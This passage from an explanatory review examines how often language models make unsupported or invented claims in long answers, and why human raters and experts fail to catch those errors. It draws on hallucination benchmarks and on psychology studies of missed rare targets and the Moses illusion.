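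| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming (share of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

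Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. But even with web search, the cited source did not support the content of 51.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. Fan and colleagues point out that paper titles appear in many places on the web, while their details often appear only in the full text, which the models could not open when it was a PDF.

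To test their checker, the researchers had two people label a little over 120 claims from ten answers, about twelve per answer. The checker agreed with them on 87.9% of the judgements about content, and the two people agreed with each other on 92.5%. If twelve claims is typical, an answer from Opus with web search would contain three or four claims that its own citations do not support. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then, and the questions are deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they do suggest what to expect from a detailed answer on a specialised subject.

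Rarity also still affects how models answer. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about paintings and papers that did not exist and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but were more likely to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure painting appears in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile.

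### How precision changes with length

A long answer has room for more errors than a short one, but it could be just as reliable per claim. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by changing only the length they asked for. They requested biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore data and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They then scored the answers with BAFE, their two-stage checker.

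Factual precision in the biographies fell with length, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The share of unsupported claims therefore grew from 5.5% to 9.5% in the biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% in the descriptions, an increase of well over half in both cases.

BAFE disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims, which is more than the difference between short and long answers. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes at every length, the trend is still real. But longer answers probably contain more obscure details, and BAFE is more likely to miss the evidence for those because it relies on one Wikipedia page and one Google search. Some of the decline may therefore come from true claims that BAFE could not confirm. Zhao and colleagues cite several earlier studies that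 found more errors in later or longer text, but also a 2024 study by Zhou and others that found no more errors in longer descriptions.

### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues examined three possible causes, using biographies written by GPT-4o. *Error propagation* means that one error leads to others. *Long context* means that a model becomes less accurate as it has to take more of its own earlier text into account. *Facts exhaustion* means that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then fills the remaining space with less reliable knowledge.

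To look for error propagation, the researchers turned each biography into a row of numbers, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one. They then calculated the *autocorrelation*, which measures how well one number in the row predicts the number *k* places later:

> r_k = [sum of (x_t − x̄) × (x_{t+k} − x̄)] ÷ [sum of (x_t − x̄)²]

Here x_t is the number in place *t* and x̄ is the average of that biography's row. The correlation r_1 was about 0.1, so a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. For claims two to eight places apart, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If errors came in long unbroken stretches, r_k would be well above zero for several values of *k*.

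The researchers also planted errors in the first sentences of biographies and had GPT-4o continue from the false versions. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

| Opening sentence | Precision of first sentence | Precision of second sentence | Precision of everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Altered | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

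The false opening barely changed the accuracy of the rest, which rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues note that these continuations also contained a little less detail, averaging 58.6 claims instead of 60.4. The test is mild, though, because in a case like Ford's the altered sentence still names the right person and profession, and a wrong birthday has little effect on the rest of a biography. Calling Ford a tennis player might well have changed the rest more.

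In the row for the original openings, precision drops by five points between the first sentence and the second. The text after the first sentence, taken as a whole, is only about one point less accurate than the second sentence, so most of the decline happens right after the opening. This fits the idea that biographies begin with the best-known facts.

Being late in a text does not by itself make a claim less reliable. The test of long context used biographies in two parts. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in about 100 to 500 words, and the second covered the career in about 200 words. Only the career section counted towards the score. Its precision was 92.50% after an early-life section of 100 words and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When the first part covered personal life, precision rose slightly as that section grew, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

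The remaining explanation was facts exhaustion. To test it, Zhao and colleagues asked for 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, and separately for 400 words on another, such as the person's career. They compared these with 400-word answers that gave 200 words to each topic, and asked for the topics in both orders so that each setting contained the same amount of text on each. The single-topic answers had to cover their topic in more depth.

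For every pair of topics, answers that stayed on one topic were two to three percentage points less accurate than equally long answers that covered both. For early life and career, precision was 86.02% when each answer stayed on one topic and 88.27% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, it was 82.49% and 85.35%.

This is good evidence that the amount written about each topic matters more than the total length, but it is less direct evidence about what the model knows. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not look inside GPT-4o to see whether its knowledge had run out, and that other models may behave differently. One of their examples fits the idea of exhaustion badly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly said that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. Its 100-word biography had dated the start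 of his term to February 2010. The shorter answer had covered this point in more detail, so the model had not run out of things to say about it.

### Five facts in one answer

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) studies this kind of failure, in which a model answers a question correctly when asked it alone but gets the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Its test, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most viewed pages and half from the least viewed. For each topic, a language model wrote five short factual questions and one long question that asks for all five facts, and the researchers corrected the few that were unsuitable. They gave the short questions and the long one separately to 16 small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which have 1 to 12 billion parameters (the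 adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned).

Most of the models got only 30% to 50% of the facts right in both short and long answers, and nearly all did better on the short questions. Between 73% and 78% of the facts had the same result both times, usually because both answers were wrong. When the results differed, the short answer was usually correct. In those cases, the models had the knowledge but failed to use it in the longer answer.

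In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily with the order in which the question asked for the facts, from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per place. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model. The later questions may also be harder, even when asked alone, because a model wrote the questions from a Wikipedia article, and articles tend to put the best-known facts first. The scores on the short questions also suggest this. If the other four facts were as easy as the first, models should get at least 51% of them right when answering one at a time, but most models scored lower.

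Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. A model was right about the next fact 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row, 30% after one wrong answer, 45% after one correct answer, and 57% after four correct answers in a row. They see this as evidence of "snowballing", in which a model that has made a false claim goes on to make others that justify it.

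This looks much stronger than the weak link between neighbouring errors in GPT-4o's biographies, but most of the difference may come from how the two studies count. The SLAQ figures appear to combine all topics and models. A model whose answers had no influence on each other could produce similar figures if it got 60% of facts right on well-known topics and 20% on obscure ones, with half of the topics in each group. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost certainly well known, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is probably obscure, and the next answer is right 24% of the time. The measured figures are 57% and 24%.

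Zhao and colleagues calculated an autocorrelation that removes this effect, because it compares each claim with the average of its own biography. A biography of an obscure person with many evenly scattered errors would show no autocorrelation. Even without that correction, the gap in SLAQ after a single answer is modest. Accuracy is 45% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one, which corresponds to an r_1 of about 0.15, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4o.

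The two tests also differ in that GPT-4o could choose which facts to put in a biography and leave out uncertain ones, whereas the SLAQ models had to supply five particular facts. The SLAQ models were also much smaller than GPT-4o and were wrong more often than right. A small model could lose track of a list of requests and make several errors in a row that a larger model would avoid.

Whether one error leads to another probably also depends on how the claims are connected. In conversations on HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later ones, and that the hallucination rate rose from one answer to the next on the three subjects that require citations. A model can keep citing a court case it invented but soon moves on from a wrong date of birth. In programming the rate fell over the conversation, because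 follow-up questions usually narrowed the task to fixing one function or handling one special case.

### From single claims to whole answers

A precision of 95% sounds reassuring to someone thinking about one claim. For a whole answer it is less so, and the arithmetic is short. If an answer has *N* claims and each has a probability *p* of being supported, then

> expected number of unsupported claims = N × (1 − p)
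>
> chance that every claim is supported = p^N

The second formula assumes that claims fail independently of one another. The first is correct whether they do or not.

Suppose a 100-word biography by GPT-4o has 20 claims and a 500-word one has 100. At the precision Zhao and colleagues measured for each length, the short biography would contain 20 × 0.055 = 1.1 unsupported claims on average, and the long one 100 × 0.095 = 9.5. Length alone would raise the average to 5.5, and the lower precision adds the other four. If errors occurred independently, the short biography would have none about 32% of the time, and the long one about once in 22,000 times.

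| Precision | 10 claims | 35 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 error expected, 35% error-free | 3.5 errors, 2.5% error-free | 10 errors, under 0.01% error-free |
| 95% | 0.5 errors, 60% error-free | 1.75 errors, 17% error-free | 5 errors, 0.6% error-free |
| 99% | 0.1 errors, 90% error-free | 0.35 errors, 70% error-free | 1 error, 37% error-free |
| 99.9% | 0.01 errors, 99% error-free | 0.035 errors, 97% error-free | 0.1 errors, 90% error-free |

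ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 averaged 35 claims. At that length, a model would need to get about 98% of its claims right to write an error-free answer half the time, and for 100 claims it would need 99.3%.

Companies sometimes report improvements in accuracy per claim and sometimes per answer. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, while its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. If the first figure means that 23% fewer claims were false, making about a quarter more claims per answer would cancel nearly all of the gain. A user who reads the whole answer would then be almost as likely to meet an error as before, although she would also get more correct information.

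Shorter answers are less likely to contain an error, even if each claim is no more reliable. At a precision of 95%, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 lowers the chance of at least one error from 64% to 40%. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's measurements, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI had also tuned that version to answer more briefly, so the 68% probably reflects both shorter answers and more reliable claims, in unknown proportions.

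### When errors cluster

The percentages for error-free answers change if errors tend to occur together, but only slightly if the link between neighbouring claims is weak. If r_1 is 0.1, as in GPT-4o's biographies, and each claim depends only on the one before it, the chance that a 35-claim answer at 95% precision has no errors rises from 17% to about 20%.

Differences between answers matter much more. Suppose a model's precision is 99% on four fifths of the questions it gets and 79% on the rest, which again averages 95%. With 35 claims per answer, 56% of all answers would now be free of errors instead of 17%. Answers would still average 1.75 errors, but there would be about one error in every three answers to the easy questions and more than seven in each answer to the difficult ones.

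The 2023 biographies show this kind of clustering. ChatGPT's precision was 58.3%. If claims had failed independently at that rate, around nine out of ten sentences with the average 4.4 claims would have mixed supported and unsupported ones, but Min and colleagues found only 40%. The comparison is rough because sentences vary in length and one with a single claim cannot be mixed, but the gap is too large for this to explain it fully. Many sentences were entirely right or entirely wrong, as one would expect when precision ranges from 80% for familiar people to 16% for rare ones.

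Overall averages understate the errors seen by people who ask mostly difficult questions. A local historian will see many more errors than the average suggests, while someone who asks only about famous scientists will see fewer.

### Claims and documents in one study

Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, measured both claims and whole documents in working conditions. DealsFlow is a system that a British investment firm uses to assess start-ups seeking funding. It reads the start-up's presentation, gathers evidence from the web and the official company register, and has a language model write a report with numbered sources. For 20 new applications, two of the firm's analysts opened the source behind every cited claim and rated the claims separately. They agreed on 92.9% of the claims, then settled their disagreements on the rest.

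| What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited claims that the source fully supported | 202 of 240 (84.2%) |
| Cited claims that the source supported at least partly | 224 of 240 (93.3%) |
| Reports that needed no correction | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Reports that needed at least one correction | 14 of 20 (70%) |

More than two-thirds of one system's reports needed correcting, even though more than 90% of its claims had at least some support and more than 80% had full support.

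The formula for independent claims roughly predicts this. The reports averaged twelve cited claims each, and 0.842 to the twelfth power is 0.13, so two or three of the 20 reports should have had full support for every claim. Six reports needed no correction, but the analysts did not correct every claim that lacked full support. Of their 29 corrections, 12 qualified claims that were overstated or only partly supported, eight removed or replaced unsupported claims, and three repaired citations. The other six added important matters that the reports had left out, which checking the reports' claims would not have found.

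The corrections were not strongly clustered either. If the 29 corrections had fallen on the 20 reports at random, four or five reports would have needed none. Six needed none, but with so few reports, that difference could easily be chance. Tang and Carson did not rate how serious the corrections were, so some of the other 14 reports may have needed only a repaired citation.

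## Why readers pass over false details

DealsFlow's reviewers opened the source behind every cited claim. Someone rating a chatbot's answer may not have time to do that. People also overlook errors in sentences they have read, including errors about things they know.

### The cost of a full check

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, recorded how long it takes to carefully review the work of deep research agents, which plan a search, read web pages and write a report. They built an automatic evaluator that splits an agent's whole run into atomic claims and actions and judges each one. To test it, two annotators with master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking reviewed 20 runs. The runs averaged 286 claims and 155 actions each, or about 8,800 items in all. One pass took 25 to 50 person-hours at 10 to 20 seconds per item, which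 is 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run.

This checking was fairly light because the annotators reviewed the evaluator's work instead of finding evidence for each claim from scratch. They checked whether it had dropped or added text, split the claims cleanly, judged the actions correctly and traced later errors to the right earlier ones. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items in the first round, about 46% in the second and about 4% in the third, with corrections to the evaluator between rounds. If both annotators went through all 20 runs each time, they spent 150 to 300 hours, not counting the time they took to settle disagreements.

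Searching for evidence takes longer, especially when there is none to find. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail in answerable ones, and spent about 30 minutes on each to confirm that no answer fitted. A rater who suspects that an event in an answer never took place has to do the same sort of search.

Wages give another estimate of how long checking takes. At the hourly rates that Min and colleagues paid, the $4 they spent on each biography would buy 10 to 16 minutes of a freelancer's time. The biographies averaged between 110 and 155 words, which most people can read in well under a minute. The freelancers could also check most claims against a single Wikipedia page, which made the work easier.

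Raters who give overall ratings work under looser arrangements. Arena's visitors can vote whenever they like. Suppose a paid rater has five minutes to compare two 500-word biographies. Reading both at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes a little over four minutes. The remaining 50 seconds would allow two to five checks at the speed of Zhan and colleagues' annotators, and the two biographies could easily contain 200 claims.

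### A model of missed errors

Suppose an answer contains *k* false claims. A reader stops to check a share *c* of all the claims, which means that she asks herself whether each of them is true and looks it up if necessary. When she checks a false claim, she recognises it as false with probability *d*. She therefore finds any particular error with probability *c* × *d*, and

> chance that she finds none of the errors = (1 − cd)^k

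The biography of Dallmeer has two errors. If the reader checks a fifth of the claims (*c* = 0.2) and recognises 60% of the false ones she checks (*d* = 0.6), she misses both errors with probability (1 − 0.2 × 0.6)² = 0.88², or 77%. She finds exactly one 21% of the time and both about 1% of the time. These values of *c* and *d* are illustrative, and experiments with planted errors give better estimates of how much readers find.

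| Share of claims checked (c) | Chance of recognising a false one (d) | No error found, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 88% | 77% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% |

A reader who checked a fifth of the claims and never misjudged one would still miss both of Dallmeer's errors 64% of the time. For someone who checks so little, checking more claims helps more than checking them more accurately. In the last column, where the answer has ten errors, the reader in the top row finds at least one 72% of the time, but she finds only 1.2 on average and misses almost nine. Catching one mistake is therefore a poor reason to trust the rest of the answer.

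The formula assumes that the reader is as likely to check a false claim as a true one, and that her chance of finding one error does not depend on whether she found another. But real readers choose what to check. If something about false claims made her twice as likely to check them, the chance of missing both of Dallmeer's errors would fall from 77% to 58%. If she mostly checked familiar facts, which are usually correct, and so checked false claims half as often, the chance would rise to 88%. If both errors were in the same sentence and she checked whole sentences, it would rise to 83%.

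Differences between raters matter more as answers get longer. Suppose half of the raters check nothing and the other half check 40% of the claims, so the average is still 20%. The chance that a randomly chosen rater misses both of two errors is 79%, barely higher than before. The chance of missing all of ten errors is 53% instead of 28%, because raters who check nothing miss every error however many there are.

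The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a reader rejects a true claim. It also combines several ways of missing an error. A reader may not have read the claim closely, which lowers *c*. She may have read it closely and believed it, or doubted it without looking it up, both of which lower *d*. For example, if she doubted three in four of the false claims she read closely and looked up four in five of those she doubted, *d* would be 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. More time might help a reader who skims or doesn't check the claims she doubts, but it would do little for one who has no doubts.

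### Hurried reading and rare errors

Psychologists have studied hurried checking mostly with pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) were interested in people who look for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, where nearly every image is harmless. Their volunteers searched for a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

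Later studies found the effect repeatedly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one. In a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training does not remove it.

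None of these people were reading AI answers, but false claims are often about as rare as the targets in such experiments. Between 5% and 10% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies failed Zhao and colleagues' check. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) collected low-prevalence tests, and in most of them 2% to 5% of the pictures contained a target.

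Caruso and colleagues describe two thresholds that can shift when targets are rare. The *quitting threshold* is how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there, and the *identification threshold* is how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target. The researchers combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and measured two quantities from signal detection theory: *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell targets from other things, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence people require before saying that a target is present. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (0.13 standard deviations) but made the criterion 1.8 standard deviations stricter. People who see few targets can still tell a knife from an umbrella, but they more readily decide that there is no knife.

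A reader affected in the same way would finish sooner and give slightly odd claims the benefit of the doubt. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, emphasized haste, because people responded faster when targets were rare and many of the misses disappeared when they could correct their last response. In a later experiment with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more targets when they were rare, even with the chance to correct. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of the pictures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

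Haste and inattention do not seem to fully explain the misses, because slowing people down did not help them find rare targets. *Individual differences* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven countermeasures, including forced slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one raised detection. It mixed in short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned after each picture whether they had been right. The searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also improved the search for rare targets, although rarity influenced the results more strongly than reward did.

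The effect is probably weaker in people who rate text. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right. In a few tasks, including one on spotting road hazards, the shift appeared only with such feedback. A rater who votes for one of two biographies does not learn afterwards which claims were false. Caruso and colleagues' estimate may also be too high in general, because the smaller studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

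A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, but a wrong date such as "1969" looks just like the correct "1966", and the evidence against it is not on the page. Errors are also rare only as a share of claims. Nearly all answers with 100 claims and 95% precision contain at least one error, so a rater who knew this would expect to find one almost every time. She is unlikely to learn this from her own work. If answers contain 1.75 errors on average and she finds 12% of them, she finds about one error per five answers. This could persuade her that errors are rarer than they are and that faster reading is safe.

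### Wrong details that fit

When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this *Moses illusion* in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their experiments and later work. Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be faulty, then asked four questions of this kind. People who had the relevant knowledge still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. The illusion disappeared when "Nixon" replaced "Moses". People accepted a wrong name more often when it was closer in meaning to the right one.

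In another version, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and people judged them true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. These statements resemble atomic claims, so the result is some evidence that splitting an answer into claims helps people notice errors. Even so, people who knew the correct facts accepted about one false statement in four.

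Replications have found the illusion at different rates. Reder and Kusbit found rates between 32% and 35% in four experiments in 1991. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested more than 900 people with 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty. Each question included an option to say that it could not be answered. Students in the first experiment gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions, and American online workers in the second gave it to 52.6%. The researchers then asked the online workers directly about each fact, for example which biblical figure had taken the animals onto the Ark. Among the questions whose facts a person knew, the rate was still 52%.

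Two further experiments tested whether people miss false details because they aren't trying. Some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12 on top of a basic €4. Across both experiments, they gave an average of 7.78 "Moses" answers to 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.92 for people without these incentives. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that each avoided error cost about €4. They conclude that lack of effort plays only a minor part.

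Most people in these experiments apparently read the wrong name without doubting it, rather than noticing it and politely ignoring it. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small slips. If people noticed a slip and then set it aside, overlooking it should take longer because it adds a step. But the participants told to overlook slips answered faster and made fewer errors.

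The usual explanation is *partial matching*. People compare a sentence roughly with what they remember and accept it when enough of it fits. *The Moses illusion* quotes the psychologists Park and Reder, who describe error detection as two passes. The first flags a possible mismatch, and the second inspects it carefully and may confirm it. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so readers who see Moses in Noah's place flag nothing and never start the inspection, though they would flag Nixon at once.

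False details in machine-written biographies, such as Dallmeer's gold medal, tend to seem plausible in context, like Moses in a question about Noah's ark, rather than out of place, like Nixon. Speckmann and Unkelbach also list studies in which people caught more faulty questions when the text was harder to process, when they were experts in the subject, or when a fishy smell in the room made them suspicious. Smooth chatbot prose is easy to process, and an assertive tone may make readers even less suspicious.

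The experiments used single trivia questions, not paragraphs of AI text, so the sizes of the effects will not carry over. They were also easier than rating in that participants usually knew the right answer and half of the questions were faulty. A rater who has never heard of Dallmeer remembers nothing that would contradict "gold medal", so she would have to look it up or guess. Expertise may make raters more likely to doubt a detail, but these results suggest that even an expert on river research would miss some wrong ones.

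### Evaluators who read chatbot answers

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge chatbot answers when they are supposed to find fault with them. The six researchers, four doctoral candidates and two professors, filled every role themselves. One collected the answers and removed the chatbots' names, three evaluated them, and two judged the same answers before analysing the evaluations. The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and the second had seven about everyday problems. In both, the evaluators scored the answers on a five-point scale and could explain their scores. The third round had six questions about subjects such as an invented summit or a UNESCO charter that does not exist, and the evaluators marked yes or no for errors and described them.

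The analysts concluded that the chatbots and the evaluators relied heavily on keywords. If an answer mentioned the right country or institution, it seemed to be about the right thing, even when the connections between the facts were wrong. Evaluators also tended to fill gaps and resolve contradictions for the chatbots. In one case, the user wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. Mistral's chatbot, LeChat, suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would usually be over by mid-May. The analysts cite this as an example of misplaced information, which evaluators rarely reported.

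When the researchers asked about the invented UNESCO charter, Google's Gemini correctly replied that it did not exist, then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. The analysts considered the list speculation, but none of the three evaluators reported it. If each evaluator independently had a 12% chance of noticing it, as in the example above, all three would miss it 68% of the time. It is debatable whether the list was an error, because Gemini had already said that the charter did not exist.

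Although evaluators scored each quality separately, in the first round they still confused correctness with depth, among other things, so a score for correctness could partly reflect how detailed an answer was. They also disagreed widely. When DeepSeek planned a journey without giving a real train timetable, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance and another gave it a middling score, and both mentioned the missing timetable. The third gave it the highest score and did not comment.

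The four chatbots' answers to a single question about bus passengers' rights totalled 3,761 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators and analysts both described the mental effort as overwhelming. Partly for this reason, Oliveira and colleagues asked fewer questions in each successive round.

*Plausibility as Failure* used three evaluators from one institution, which is too few to show how common any of this is, and it didn't measure what share of the errors they found. Its reporting is also inconsistent in places. The text includes DeepSeek and LeChat among the chatbots, while an overview of the rounds lists Claude and Copilot instead. A larger problem is that the researchers inferred how people read from their scores and comments, without recording where the evaluators looked or which sources they opened. An evaluator who skimmed past a contradiction and one who read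 it and explained it away would therefore leave the same record. The study is useful as a description of what happens with real chatbot answers, but it doesn't show which kind of miss is most common.

### Doubts that nobody follows up

The evidence is thinnest on readers who doubt a claim but do not follow up. In the Moses experiments, participants who had a vague suspicion could answer "don't know" without penalty. Those who stood to lose money did this more often, on 2.37 of the 20 faulty questions compared with 1.75 for people without incentives, but they did not identify reliably more of the faulty questions. They also had no way to look up what was wrong.

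The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study could look things up, and sometimes did. In the second round, they paid more attention to the references but judged them inconsistently. They sometimes searched for other sources even when the ones provided were credible, and sometimes gave good scores to answers whose links did not work. The researchers do not report whether those evaluators had tried the links.

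Doubts also take time to settle, and when errors are rare, most doubts turn out to be unfounded. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, five of them false, and a careful reader doubts three quarters of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones. She has about 13 doubts, nine or ten of them about true claims. At the pace implied by Min and colleagues' wages, about 14 to 37 seconds per claim, settling them would take three to eight minutes if she had a good source open. Without one, a single doubt about an event that never happened could take half an hour.

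To check whether Dallmeer won the gold medal, a rater would have to find the society's list of past winners, which might be in German. If the claim turned out to be false, she could only take a point off.

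## How often readers find errors, alone and with help

The last section had to assume how often a reader recognises a false claim when she checks it. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in a text and counting how many of them people find. They can also give people help, such as another model's criticism or search results, and count again.

### One wrong conclusion in a short answer

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether 15 answers from GPT-5 were correct. Participants did not solve the questions themselves. The questions came from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One states that freedom of speech is important in modern society, and asks whether this assumes that it has not always been important to democracy. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion.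 Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged.

The answers had 42 to 150 words, with an average of 82, and the researchers sorted them by length into three groups. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case that a participant judged an answer correctly:

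> log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + effect of the answer being right or wrong + effect of its length group + effect of the combination + baseline of the question

The last term, a *random intercept*, allows some questions to be harder than others.

| Length of answer | Rejected a wrong answer (95% interval) | Accepted a correct answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7–42.2%) | 71.5% (53.3–84.7%) |
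| Medium | 54.2% (36.2–71.3%) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6%) |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9–49.1%) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7%) |

People accepted about 75% of the short wrong answers and 72% of the short correct ones, so they could not tell them apart. They did much better with medium-length answers, but still caught only slightly more than half of the wrong ones.

Friedman and colleagues had predicted that people would do best at medium length. They think such answers give readers enough structure to follow the reasoning without overwhelming them. The way they planted the errors suggests another explanation, because the wrong conclusion contradicted the analysis before it. Some participants noticed this, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A short analysis gives readers little to compare with the conclusion, while a long one gives them more to remember when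 they reach it.

The pattern may also have arisen by chance from the questions used. Each length group had about five answers, of which two or three were wrong on average. Each question came with only one answer, so a single obvious mistake in a medium-length answer would raise the figure for the whole group. The baseline for each question can't fully correct for this with so few questions. The regression also has no baseline for each person, although some people probably accept nearly everything. The three intervals for wrong answers overlap. Friedman and colleagues add that longer answers took longer to read, so they cannot separate the effect of length from that of time or fatigue.

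As in rating, people gave one verdict on a whole text, but the task differs from rating a long factual answer in most other ways. Even the "long" answers were only about as long as the 2023 biographies. Each wrong answer had one error, always in the conclusion, and a careful reader could find it without looking anything up, unlike the wrong year in Dallmeer's biography. The experiment is decent evidence that people often accept a wrong answer even when the evidence against it is in front of them, but it provides little evidence about the best length for a biography.

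### Experts in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested people who should be far better at finding factual errors. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering, rather than more senior researchers, who had often paid less attention to fine detail in a pilot. Each student wrote six research questions in areas where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Three deep research systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source, wrote reports on the questions. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident about checking.

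A report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. The researchers therefore picked about 40 sentences per report, favouring those most important to its argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts marked each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and a sentence failed if any part of it was bad. They earned about $30 an hour on average, and received full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

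The hidden test consisted of claims whose status the researchers already knew, which made up about a quarter of the items. Some were true sentences with a narrow scope and a citation, which a model and then a person had compared with the cited source. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had made false. They modelled the changes on errors they had seen deep research systems make:

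- One report credited a 2025 study by Guo and others with a finding about mobile genes in soil bacteria, and a 2012 study by Forsberg and others with a finding about less mobile ones. The altered sentence swapped the two studies.
- Another report estimated that about one bacterial cell in 1,000 in typical soils affected by people carries a certain kind of resistance gene. The altered sentence said one in 300.
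- A third reported that "grit" was among the factors linked to better listening scores in language learners, and that motivation and age also played roles. The altered sentence made grit the primary factor and gave the others little influence.

Like Dallmeer's gold medal, these errors fit their context. The researchers didn't need to be experts to make them, because they only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong.

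The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This figure includes correct verdicts on true claims, so it is not the share of errors they found, and it depends on how many of the claims were false. The main test set had 143 hidden claims, 120 false and 23 true. Someone who marked every one unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%.

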